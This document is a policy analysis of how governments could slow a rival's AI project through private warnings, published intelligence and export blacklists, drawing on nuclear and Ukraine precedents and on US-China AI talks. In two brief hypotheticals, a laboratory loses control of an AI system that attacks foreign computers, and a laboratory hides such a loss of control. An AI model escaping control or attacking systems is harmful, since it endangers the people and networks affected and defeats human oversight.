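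During 1975, American officials privately told Seoul to give up the plant it was buying from France. South Korea stood to lose American loans for its next nuclear power reactor, and Ambassador Richard Sneider warned that the plant would endanger the wider partnership, including military ties. Washington also pressed France, as well as Canada, which was negotiating to sell Seoul a reactor. South Korea dropped the plant in January 1976. That May, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review the entire relationship if Seoul still pursued a bomb.

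Taiwan took longer to persuade. It had a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, and it was working on ways to extract plutonium from the fuel. In September 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised the United States that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. American experts who visited a few months later found activity that did not fit the promise, so in 1977 Washington expanded its demands, telling Taiwan to end its reprocessing work and stop the reactor while the two governments settled what to do with the fuel. Taiwan complied; it depended on the United States for weapons, a defence treaty and the fuel for its nuclear power stations.

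Taiwan later restarted the reactor and resumed some of the secret work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of its nuclear research institute and a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) informant, left for the United States. Washington then demanded that Taiwan close the reactor for good. President Lee Teng-hui, who had just taken office, agreed.

In each case the United States could name a specific plant or reactor, and inspectors could see whether it was running. Even so, Taiwan broke its first promise within a year, and the United States needed an informant inside the programme to detect the later work. An AI laboratory would be harder to monitor than a reactor, and it could resume forbidden research overnight.

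### The warning to Moscow

In November 2021 President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow, where Burns told Russian officials what the United States knew about preparations for an invasion of Ukraine. He also spoke to President Putin by phone and warned him that Russia would face severe economic and political consequences. Burns later said he left more troubled than he had arrived. The United States later published some of its intelligence, and Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

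In theory, this warning had several strengths. It came from a senior envoy who knew Russia well, the demand was clear, and satellites could show whether Russian troops went home. It was also closer to deterrence than to compellence, because the invasion had not started. But Putin badly wanted control of Ukraine, and Russia had lived under Western sanctions since 2014. In December Biden said publicly that he was not considering sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. If Putin expected a quick victory, he may have found economic penalties acceptable.

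Warning Putin privately could spare him embarrassment but not change what he expected to gain. The same problem would arise with a government that thinks AI will decide which country dominates the century.

### How much depended on American protection

South Korea and Taiwan both relied on the United States to protect them from a dangerous neighbour. About 40,000 American troops were stationed in South Korea, and Park had said in 1975 that his country would build nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. A programme that drove the Americans away would have left South Korea less safe for years. China does not face this choice, because it has its own nuclear weapons and the United States is the power it most wants to be safe from.

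The Taiwanese case of 1988 suggests that a formal guarantee is not essential, because the American defence treaty had ended eight years earlier. But Taiwan still bought American arms and hoped for American help in a war with China. Taiwan's need for reactor fuel more closely resembles an AI developer's need for chips. That kind of leverage may be weakening. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

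A rival that does not depend on the coercing state for protection can still give way to a private demand. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed an answer by the next day. He added that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept that promise secret. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba. By then, however, the American navy had surrounded the island and troops were preparing to invade. Moscow also gained the withdrawal from Turkey, and spy planes could confirm that the Soviet missiles had left Cuba.

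Other successes against rivals may remain secret, so these cases are not enough to estimate a success rate. They suggest that a private demand works when the target depends on the sender, or when the target fears an attack and gets a concession it can use. A Chinese AI project threatened only with trade restrictions meets neither condition very well.

### The channels between Washington and Beijing

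The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Before their next summit in September, the United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the negotiators did not discuss American controls on advanced chips.

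At the September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two armed forces are also to improve their crisis communications.

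Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would report. The name is also unsettled. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" for AI, while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

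In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out a fuller agenda. He said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected.

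Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication about safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without a human involved. VOA reported that no written statement included this understanding. Without a text, neither side can be sure what the other counts as "major" or as human involvement. The understanding also does not limit how powerful a model either country may train.

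### Whether an accident channel can carry a threat

Leaders can use a hotline to make threats. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin used the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow to warn President Johnson that Moscow would take action, including military action, unless Israel stopped its advance. Some people compare the new channel to that line, but the line connected leaders in any kind of crisis, and its users did not depend on each other to volunteer bad news.

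A channel for reporting AI accidents depends on keeping coercive demands out of it. Suppose a Chinese laboratory loses control of an AI system that then attacks foreign computers, and Beijing reports it so that nobody mistakes the attack for a deliberate one. If Washington responded by demanding that the laboratory close, Beijing would have a good reason not to report the next accident, and Washington would lose warnings about the projects it fears most. American officials would have the same reason for silence if China responded that way to an American accident.

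It makes more sense to deliver a threat through an ambassador, an intelligence chief or the leaders themselves, and to keep the accident channel for facts. The broader dialogue can still help to prepare a demand. If experts from both countries agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, a later demand can refer to those tests instead of new terms. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, also values such talks for what they reveal about China's progress and weaknesses. If Chinese officials see the talks mainly as a way to collect intelligence, they will probably reveal less.

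Trump's public statements would make it harder for him to accept a Chinese demand that the United States slow down. After the September summit he said that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported. If he accepted a limit and the deal leaked, voters could hold those words against him. Beijing's best chance would be to ask quietly for something an American developer could present as its own safety decision.

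### How much delay a warning can buy

If the rival agrees to halt both training and research for three months, its project is delayed by about three months. Halting only training delays the project less, because researchers can use the time to find better methods. If a project needs a year of work with today's methods, and methods improve threefold a year, a three-month training halt delays the finish by only about a month and a half.

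The effect of a private demand also depends on how likely the rival is to agree. If a rival has a 5 percent chance of accepting a three-month halt to a project already under way, the expected delay is less than five days. The odds should be better for a demand that the rival not take a step it has yet to take, or for a limit that would bind both countries.

Even a few days may justify sending an envoy, but the target can prepare while the sender waits for an answer. A developer that doubles its compute every six months will add about a quarter to its stock of chips during 60 days' notice of an export ban, and more if it rushes its orders. The sender can avoid this by preparing the ban before the envoy leaves and setting a deadline of only a few days. It can also warn of a different penalty that the target cannot escape by stockpiling.

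The target will learn more about the sender's resolve if a senior official names a specific step that the sender can take soon. The Berlin evidence suggests that it will learn even more from the step itself. If the sender refuses an export licence on the promised day, its next private message will be easier to believe, but letting the deadline pass without consequences gives the target reason to ignore the next warning.

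## Publishing intelligence about a covert project

If a private demand fails, a government can publish what its intelligence services know about the rival's project. The developer keeps its chips and staff, as it does after a private warning, but allied governments, suppliers and the rival's own citizens now know about the project. In *Coercive Disclosure*, Riemer and Sobelman (2019) use the title phrase to mean publishing secret intelligence to change a target's behaviour.

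### How exposure puts pressure on a target

Riemer and Sobelman, both veterans of Israeli military intelligence, argue that a disclosure can work as a threat even if the sender makes no explicit threat. The target learns that somebody has seen its plans and must wonder what else the sender knows and whether an attack will follow. A disclosure is also harder to ignore than a private message, because other people start asking questions. The sender can release its evidence a piece at a time, exposing more of the target's secrets for as long as the target refuses to comply.

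Israel used this method against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, which was setting up workshops to turn ordinary rockets into precision-guided missiles. Bombing the workshops risked a war, because Hezbollah had made clear that it would retaliate for attacks in Lebanon. In September 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu instead showed the United Nations General Assembly a map of Beirut marked with three secret sites. According to an Israeli intelligence official whom Riemer and Sobelman cite, Hezbollah emptied the sites within days. It then continued the work elsewhere, and Israel had limited success in getting other governments to press Hezbollah or its sponsor, Iran.

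Riemer and Sobelman conclude that disclosure is often not enough by itself and works better alongside credible threats and military force. In a later article, they add that it can fail against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public and foreign pressure. A clandestine group is unusually vulnerable to disclosure because it needs secrecy to survive. A large AI developer needs secrecy for some of its research, but it can still operate when its existence is public.

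A publicity campaign can also hurt the government that runs it. In the early 1960s Israel publicised the work of German scientists on Egypt's missiles. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, wanted good relations with West Germany and reined in the campaign, and his intelligence chief resigned. Riemer and Podeh (2026), in *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, use the episode to show that such a campaign can fall short of its aims, go further than the government intended or harm its diplomatic relations.

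### Planning a release

An official should settle the purpose first, because it determines what to publish and how to judge the result.

| Purpose | What to publish | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the target to stop | Enough to show the target that its secret is out | The work stops |
| Remove a pretext | The planned excuse, before the rival uses it | The rival drops the excuse, or few people believe it |
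| Rally allies | Evidence that allies can check for themselves | Allies join the pressure |

A buyer might use weather forecasting as a pretext to import chips that it intends to use for training a military model. Publishing the real plan beforehand would make it harder for the supplier's government to approve the sale.

How a state uses proof of a covert project depends partly on how much leverage it has. *Caught Red-Handed* (Pauly and Nutt 2021) argues that a state with strong leverage can use its proof as blackmail, threatening to publish while letting the wrongdoer save face. A state with less leverage tends to share its proof with others who have more. If it doesn't trust them to act, it publishes, so that they will look like hypocrites if they do nothing. By this reasoning, Washington should start in private when a Chinese developer depends on American chips. Beijing has less direct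 control over American developers and might do better to publish evidence that Congress, the courts and the developers' own employees could act on.

The sender must next decide how much evidence to release. *First an Inch, then a Mile* (Riemer 2022) describes how Israel's intelligence services traditionally regarded any exposure as damaging to their work. The target will look for the leak and close it, and may kill an informant. Publication also uses up knowledge that the sender might need in a war. A satellite photograph of a data centre reveals little about the sender's sources, but if only 20 people have seen a laboratory's training records, publishing a page of them puts all 20 under suspicion.

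A sender can reduce this danger by finding the same fact in a less sensitive source. In 1917 British codebreakers intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. They obtained a second copy from a telegraph office in Mexico City, which let them hide that they were reading transatlantic cable messages. An AI disclosure could likewise start from a secret report but publicly cite commercial satellite pictures and company records.

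People judge an accusation partly by who makes it. Chaudoin and Lim model how audiences respond to accusations and find that an accusation is most likely to persuade people who trust the source and do not already agree with it. Others may become more hostile to the accuser. An American claim about a Chinese laboratory may therefore persuade few people in China, and a government that buys from both countries may prefer to hear such a claim from independent analysts.

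Finally, the sender has to expect the target to deny the project. It can hold back some evidence for when the target demands proof, but it should also decide whether it needs a confession. If its aim is to stop the project, it succeeds if the target halts work, even if the target falsely denies that the project existed.

### The warnings about Ukraine

The American and British releases before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine are the best-known recent example. After Burns's trip to Moscow in November 2021, the two governments began to publish Russia's plans:

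- **3 December 2021:** *The Washington Post* reported, from American officials and an unclassified intelligence document, that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022.
- **14 January 2022:** American officials said that Russia had sent operatives to eastern Ukraine to stage an attack on Russia's own proxy forces as an excuse to invade.
- **22 January:** The British Foreign Office said that Moscow was looking to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, and named a former member of parliament, Yevhen Murayev, as a possible candidate.
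- **3 February:** American officials said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and with actors playing mourners.
- **11 February:** National security adviser Jake Sullivan said that an invasion could begin any day.
- **17 February:** Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council what he expected Russia to do, starting with an invented pretext. The British defence ministry published a map of possible invasion routes.
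- **18 February:** President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.
- **24 February:** Russia invaded.

Zegart, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution, writes that the American government had never revealed so much about an adversary in such detail or so fast.

The releases probably helped to spoil Russia's pretexts. On 18 February separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine announced an emergency evacuation, but metadata showed that they had recorded their videos two days earlier. Journalists were already looking for staged events and quickly reported this. The effect on the fake attack film is harder to judge because the United States published no evidence for it. Russia may have dropped the plan because of the exposure or for another reason, or may never have settled on it.

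The warnings also gave allied governments time to prepare sanctions. Germany suspended the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline on 22 February, after Russia recognised the separatist regions, and the European Union, Britain and the United States imposed severe sanctions within days of the invasion. The releases only partly explain this response, because the invasion itself united the allies. Many French and German officials had doubted that Russia would invade, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when it did.

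Publication did not stop the invasion, and it hurt Ukraine, which it was meant to help. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. A month into the war, Riemer (2022) concluded in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* that disclosure has limited power. Like Burns's private warning, the releases did not make Putin expect consequences serious enough to stop him.

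### South Africa's test site

Weapons programmes resemble AI projects more than a massing army does, since much of the work takes place indoors and over years. In July 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a nuclear test site that South Africa was building in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter about it on 6 August and to Britain's prime minister two days later. Britain first learned of the site from the letter to its prime minister, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

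Moscow had little influence over South Africa, but the United States and France supplied the country's nuclear industry. On 8 August the Soviet news agency TASS announced that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test. A State Department cable (1977) records that Moscow also accused the United States, other NATO members and Israel of helping the weapons programme. Washington would now look like an accomplice unless it acted, which fits Pauly and Nutt's account of why a state with little leverage publishes its evidence.

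American officials were not certain what the site was for. In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, a State Department memorandum of 13 August, Farley (1977) advised acting anyway, because waiting might increase the risk of a test. He proposed asking France to join a demand for an inspection and giving South Africa only a few days to answer, so that it had little time to disguise the site. He was also prepared to let South Africa dismantle the site without admitting its purpose if it promised not to test, opened all its nuclear plants to inspection and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

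*The Art of Coercion*, by Pauly of Brown University, describes what followed. On 18 August the American ambassador threatened serious consequences for the whole relationship, and France threatened to cut off fuel for a South African power station. The foreign minister, Pik Botha, demanded proof, and the Americans offered photographs. Carter wrote on a memorandum that he wanted no test, and that the South Africans could lie about their plans if they needed to save face. South Africa called off the test and gave assurances that it would not develop or test nuclear explosives. Carter announced these assurances on 23 August.

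South Africa then built the bomb in secret. Its leaders believed they would face sanctions over apartheid whatever they did about nuclear weapons. Andre Buys, who later led work on the country's nuclear strategy, recalled, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South Africa finished its first device by the end of 1979. The CIA apparently never learned of the building where South Africa kept its weapons.

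Exposure therefore stopped a visible step but not the project, and it may not have delayed South Africa much. Brzezinski (1977) reported to Carter in *Information Items* that intelligence analysts saw no overriding pressure on South Africa to test soon and expected it to continue towards a weapon. An AI developer could similarly cancel a closely watched training run and continue its research at smaller sites.

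### Fordow and Iraq

Iran built the Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American, British and French intelligence services had watched the site for some time, and Iran apparently found out. On 21 September 2009 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building a new plant. Four days later President Obama and the French and British leaders announced that Iran had hidden the plant for years. They argued that its size, about 3,000 centrifuges, did not fit a peaceful programme.

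Inspectors visited in October, and Russia and China voted for further UN sanctions the following June. Iran kept building and began enriching uranium at Fordow around the end of 2011, close to the date it had given the IAEA, so exposure seems to have caused little delay. But exposure made the plant much less useful for building a bomb in secret, because inspectors visited it regularly. An exposed AI data centre would lose less of its value, since no international agency has the right to inspect it.

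The Iraqi case shows how serious the consequences of an error can be. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. Much of the information about the laboratories came from a defector, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. The United States and its allies invaded in March and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

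NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, compares the American government's use of intelligence on Iraq with President Kennedy's disclosure of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. In both cases the government presented intelligence as fact to prepare people for drastic action, but its conclusions were correct only about Cuba. Photographs of Cuba showed the missiles, while photographs of Iraq showed buildings and vehicles whose purpose analysts had to guess. Photographs of a data centre are more like those of Iraq.

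A false accusation also makes compliance impossible. Iraq could not hand over weapons it did not have, and its failure to do so looked like defiance. A laboratory that has not automated its research likewise cannot prove that it has stopped. The accuser loses credibility in later disputes too. The memory of Iraq was one reason that European officials and journalists doubted American warnings about Ukraine in 2022.

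### When exposure encourages imitators

Even an accurate disclosure can make the problem worse. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson describe two ways in which publicising one country's violation of a rule can lead others to break it. Under what they call the threat mechanism, a country that learns of a rival's weapon may feel that it needs one too. Under the pessimism mechanism, governments discover that violations are more common than they thought, so breaking the rule looks less shameful.

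Their model has an enforcer with secret information, a violator, and another state deciding whether to follow the violator. In a simplified version with invented numbers, obeying the rule is worth 5 points to the undecided state. Building a bomb is worth 2 points, plus 4 more if it needs to match the violator's. If the undecided state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the violator is building a bomb, its own bomb is worth 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 points, so it obeys. If the enforcer proves that the violator is building one, the value rises to 6 points and the undecided state builds a bomb as well.

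The enforcer should therefore publish if the violator is likely to stop or if other states are unlikely to imitate the violator. Otherwise, it should keep the intelligence secret.

Carnegie and Carson tested this against how the United States handled 13 secret nuclear programmes. It concealed what it knew about five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each case, American officials thought the country was unlikely to stop and its neighbours were likely to respond. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote of Israel's bomb that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The United States shared or published its information about the other eight.

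The documents are good evidence of what American officials feared, but weaker evidence that publicity would have caused more countries to build bombs. Carnegie and Carson also count private briefings to other governments as publicity, so their results do not show that eight public announcements were wise. South Africa does not fit the pattern well, because Carter spoke about the Kalahari site at a press conference.

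Concealment also has a drawback, as Carnegie and Carson acknowledge, because governments that know an enforcer sometimes hides violations may suspect programmes that do not exist. In the example above, the undecided state would build a bomb even without a disclosure if it thought the chance of a hidden programme was above 75 percent.

No treaty forbids countries from building very powerful AI, so a disclosure today would reveal little rule-breaking for others to copy. The threat mechanism applies much more strongly, because a government that learns its rival may soon have a decisive advantage has a strong reason to speed up its own work.

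### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Outsiders can learn a good deal about the physical side of an AI project and much less about the research.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | New buildings, cooling equipment, substations | Who uses the machines, and for what |
| Power connections and consumption | The rough scale of the computing | Whether the chips are training models or serving customers |
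| Orders, customs records and suppliers' accounts | The number and type of chips bought | Smuggled chips, rented computing, final location |
| Job advertisements and published papers | Areas of research | Methods that the laboratory keeps secret |
| Tests of released models | What those models can do at a minimum | What unreleased models can do |

Even physical evidence needs interpretation. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a data centre drawing 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them and perform 10^27 operations in nine to ten months. If it held newer chips that did four times as much work per watt, the same run would take about two and a half months. An analyst who knew only the power consumption could therefore misjudge the finish date by more than half a year. The developer might also spread the run over several sites.

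A new training method leaves no such traces. It exists in code, internal records and the heads of a few researchers, so finding it without hacking the developer usually takes an informant. A better method may also reduce the number of chips a project needs, which would make the project less visible. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model's quality surprised many people outside China. A competitor sometimes has its own evidence, as when a developer accuses a rival of distillation, but this shows only one of the rival's methods.

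An honest disclosure would separate verifiable claims from forecasts. Other governments can check whether a company has installed 100,000 advanced chips at a particular site, but they would mostly have to take on trust a forecast that the company will have superintelligence by spring.

### Announcing that a rival is close

The second kind of claim would attract far more attention and is also the most likely to speed up everyone else. If Washington announced that a Chinese laboratory was about to fully automate AI research, American developers would have a strong argument for more computing and less safety testing. Other governments might start their own projects. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring forward some of its releases. That news came from the developer itself, but an intelligence agency's announcement would create the same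 incentive.

A false announcement could also have this effect. In the late 1950s, American politicians and newspapers warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range missiles than the United States. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had only a few. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although fear of the gap was not the only reason.

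Publishing proof of a better AI training method could help every competitor copy it, a danger that did not arise when Russia's plans to invade Ukraine were published. Even confirming that an approach works would help competitors decide what to research.

A sender can limit this risk by publishing evidence of danger instead of success. Suppose it learns that a laboratory lost control of an AI system for two days and hid the fact. Publishing this gives competitors little worth copying, and it gives the laboratory's own government a reason to intervene. If the sender has evidence only of rapid progress, it will often do better to privately brief the few governments that can restrict the project's supplies. But any of those governments with its own AI project may respond by speeding it up.

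### Delay and resolve

Exposure alone will usually delay an AI project very little. Hezbollah could empty a workshop in days. A developer would need longer to move a large data centre, but it has no reason to move unless it expects an attack or a cut in supplies. It may restrict access to its research while it looks for the leak, which could slow the work for a while.

Exposing a smuggling network could do more. Suppose a developer plans to double its computing power every six months and gets a quarter of its new chips through front companies. If exposure stops those shipments and the smugglers need three months to set up new companies, the developer will be about 20 days behind schedule at the end of the three months. The delay would grow if suppliers and transit countries used the information to keep the network closed.

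Publishing intelligence sends the target an ambiguous signal about the sender's resolve. A sender that gives up a valuable source cannot get it back, and a leader who has called a project a grave danger will look weak if it continues. Both suggest that the sender is serious. But a government that means to bomb a site has good reason to keep quiet about it. In 2011 Israeli officials gave *The Washington Post* a map of some 950 Hezbollah installations, many of which the air force would have attacked in a war. Riemer and Sobelman explain that Israel preferred to use the information to avoid a war. Biden's warnings about Ukraine sent a similarly mixed message, because he published Russia's plans while ruling out sending American troops to fight.

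A government can make its intentions clearer by taking action at the same time as it publishes the intelligence. When Kennedy revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba, he announced a naval blockade in the same speech. A government that exposes an AI project could, in the same statement, list the companies that its own firms may no longer supply.

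## Blacklisting companies and laboratories

The American government's main blacklist is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, laboratories and people that may not receive controlled American goods or technology without a licence. Unlike a warning or a disclosure, a listing takes supplies away from a developer, but it is milder than a national chip ban because it doesn't affect trade with the rest of the country.

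### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the list, but the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on it. The committee's members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure:

1. Any member agency sends a proposal to the chair, who comes from Commerce.
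2. The members vote within 30 days of receiving it, unless they all agree to wait. A majority can add a company.
3. An agency that dislikes the result can take the matter to two higher committees and finally to the President.
4. BIS drafts the change and publishes it, without having to give advance notice or ask for public comments.

To list a company under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The company need not have broken any law. When BIS listed the cloud company Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba in November 2026, it cited a risk that they would divert chips but did not identify a specific violation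 by the Alibaba unit, Global Times reported. The standard is probably broad enough to cover an AI project that American officials simply consider dangerous.

A listed company can ask the committee to take it off the list, but removal requires a unanimous vote. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules that let companies challenge an agency in court.

### What a listing stops

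In January 2025 the United States listed Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), the Beijing developer of the GLM models. The entry covered ten companies in the group. BIS said in the Federal Register (2025) that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Anyone who wants to send them an item that falls under American export rules now needs a licence. Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", refusing them unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Goods already on their way to Zhipu had about a month to arrive.

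American export rules apply to goods leaving the United States, to American goods resold abroad, and to foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. For some listed companies, BIS adds a marking called footnote 4, which extends the licence requirement to many foreign goods made with American technology or machines. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American machines, so the requirement can apply to advanced chips made almost anywhere.

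Zhipu's entry lacks this footnote. Two months later, BIS applied it to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, and to six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, according to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The difference had less effect because separate rules already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to anyone in China. Those rules also make a listing less damaging to a Chinese AI developer than to a company that could otherwise buy freely.

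A listed laboratory can keep using the chips it has, buy Chinese ones, read published research and download other developers' open models. It can also ask an unlisted company to buy American goods on its behalf. That would be illegal, but the seller may not know who the real customer is. BIS can respond by privately notifying sellers that they need a licence to supply a suspected front company, without waiting to add it to the public list.

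### Lists that restrict American purchases

The Defense Department keeps a separate list of companies that it believes help China's armed forces. Officials call it the 1260H list, after a section of a defence law. The list restricts the Pentagon's contracts with those companies and, from 2027, its purchases of their products through third parties, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. American firms can still sell to listed companies.

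The Pentagon added Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, to its blacklist on 8 June 2026, and Alibaba sued that month. A related law barred the Pentagon from dealing with any company whose lobbyists also worked for a listed firm. According to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*, lobbyists had to choose between Alibaba and American defence contractors, and they dropped Alibaba. On 26 October a federal judge in California ordered the government to stop enforcing the ban in Alibaba's case. Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) reports that the judge thought Alibaba would probably succeed in arguing that the ban violated its rights to free speech and to petition the government. Alibaba remains on the list because the court wants to examine the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on the listing.

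On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued an exclusion order against DeepSeek, which requires all federal civilian agencies to stop using it. *Sanctions Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, notes that intelligence agencies had been under a similar order since December 2025. Federal suppliers must also keep DeepSeek out of their systems, including tools that other companies built on its open models. The department is concerned that whatever government employees type into DeepSeek may go to servers in China, where the authorities can demand access.

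| Measure | What it restricts | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Supplies of goods and technology under American export rules | Buy Chinese chips, use published research, sell its products |
| 1260H list | Pentagon purchases from the company | Buy from American firms as before |
| Exclusion order | Government use of the company's products | Buy from American firms as before, sell to private customers |

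Steptoe expects the order to discourage some Western companies from using DeepSeek. Lost sales could eventually leave the developer with less money for research, but neither the 1260H list nor an exclusion order takes away any of its chips. Either measure would probably do very little to slow a project.

### What listed AI developers did next

The day before its listing took effect, Zhipu said in a statement that Geopolitechs reproduced that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business. Its later record largely supports the second claim, which Zhipu had reason to make to its customers whether or not it was true. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 that June. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, five times the figure a year earlier, and its research spending rose by 37 percent, according to The Standard's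 *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

Zhipu's models also stayed competitive. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* that the company was closing the gap with American developers in cybersecurity models. According to Zhipu's own results, its next model, GLM-5.3, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding software flaws but did worse at the harder task of exploiting them.

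Zhipu might have moved even faster without the listing. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is a rough comparison because it faced the same national chip controls but was not on the Entity List. If the listing had done serious damage, Zhipu should have fallen behind Moonshot. But according to Steptoe, American officials have alleged that both companies have models with cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos. A comparison of two companies cannot rule out a delay of a few weeks or months, but it makes a delay of a year unlikely.

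Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but ran late. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a source who thought new American limits on data centres abroad could push the release into 2027. If the source was right, Zhipu was still relying on foreign computing nearly two years after it was blacklisted.

The listing may also have made Zhipu less dependent on American technology. The company says it tested its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash model entirely on Chinese-made chips, and it has worked with Huawei on training systems. National chip controls also push every Chinese developer away from American technology, so it is hard to tell how much the listing added, but any such shift makes the next chip ban less effective.

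The laboratories and suppliers listed in March 2025 kept working too. In June, BAAI released RoboBrain 2.0, a model for controlling robots, and in October it released Emu3.5, which handles text, images and video. Inspur's main server company reported revenue of about 80 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, up 90 percent from a year earlier, although much of that growth came before the listing.

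### Huawei's fall and recovery

Huawei shows what a listing can do over a longer period. The United States listed it in May 2019, when it was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment and second-largest maker of smartphones. The company's annual reports give these figures, in billions of yuan:

| Year | Total revenue | Consumer business (mainly phones) | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
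| 2018 | 721 | 349 | 102 |
| 2019 | 859 | 467 | 132 |
| 2020 | 891 | 483 | 142 |
| 2021 | 637 | 243 | 143 |
| 2022 | 642 | 214 | 161 |
| 2023 | 704 | 251 | 165 |
| 2024 | 862 | 339 | 180 |

Huawei's revenue grew by 19 percent in 2019, the year of the listing. The company stocked up on parts, raising its inventories from about 97 billion to 167 billion yuan that year, and temporary licences let American firms continue some business with it. Huawei also designed its own phone processors, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. The original listing did not stop TSMC from supplying them, because the chips contained too little American material to fall under the rules.

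In 2020, the United States extended its export controls on Huawei to chips that foreign manufacturers made for the company with American technology. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September, 16 months after the United States blacklisted it. Huawei's consumer revenue halved in 2021. Part of the fall came from its sale of Honor, a cheaper phone brand, but Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get the parts.

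In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in China by the chipmaker SMIC, which had itself been on the Entity List since December 2020. The cut-off had therefore kept Huawei from getting new advanced phone chips for almost three years. SMIC made the processor with an older generation of manufacturing technology than TSMC had used for Huawei in 2020. By 2024 Huawei's total revenue was only 3 percent below its peak, but its consumer business was still 30 percent smaller than in 2020.

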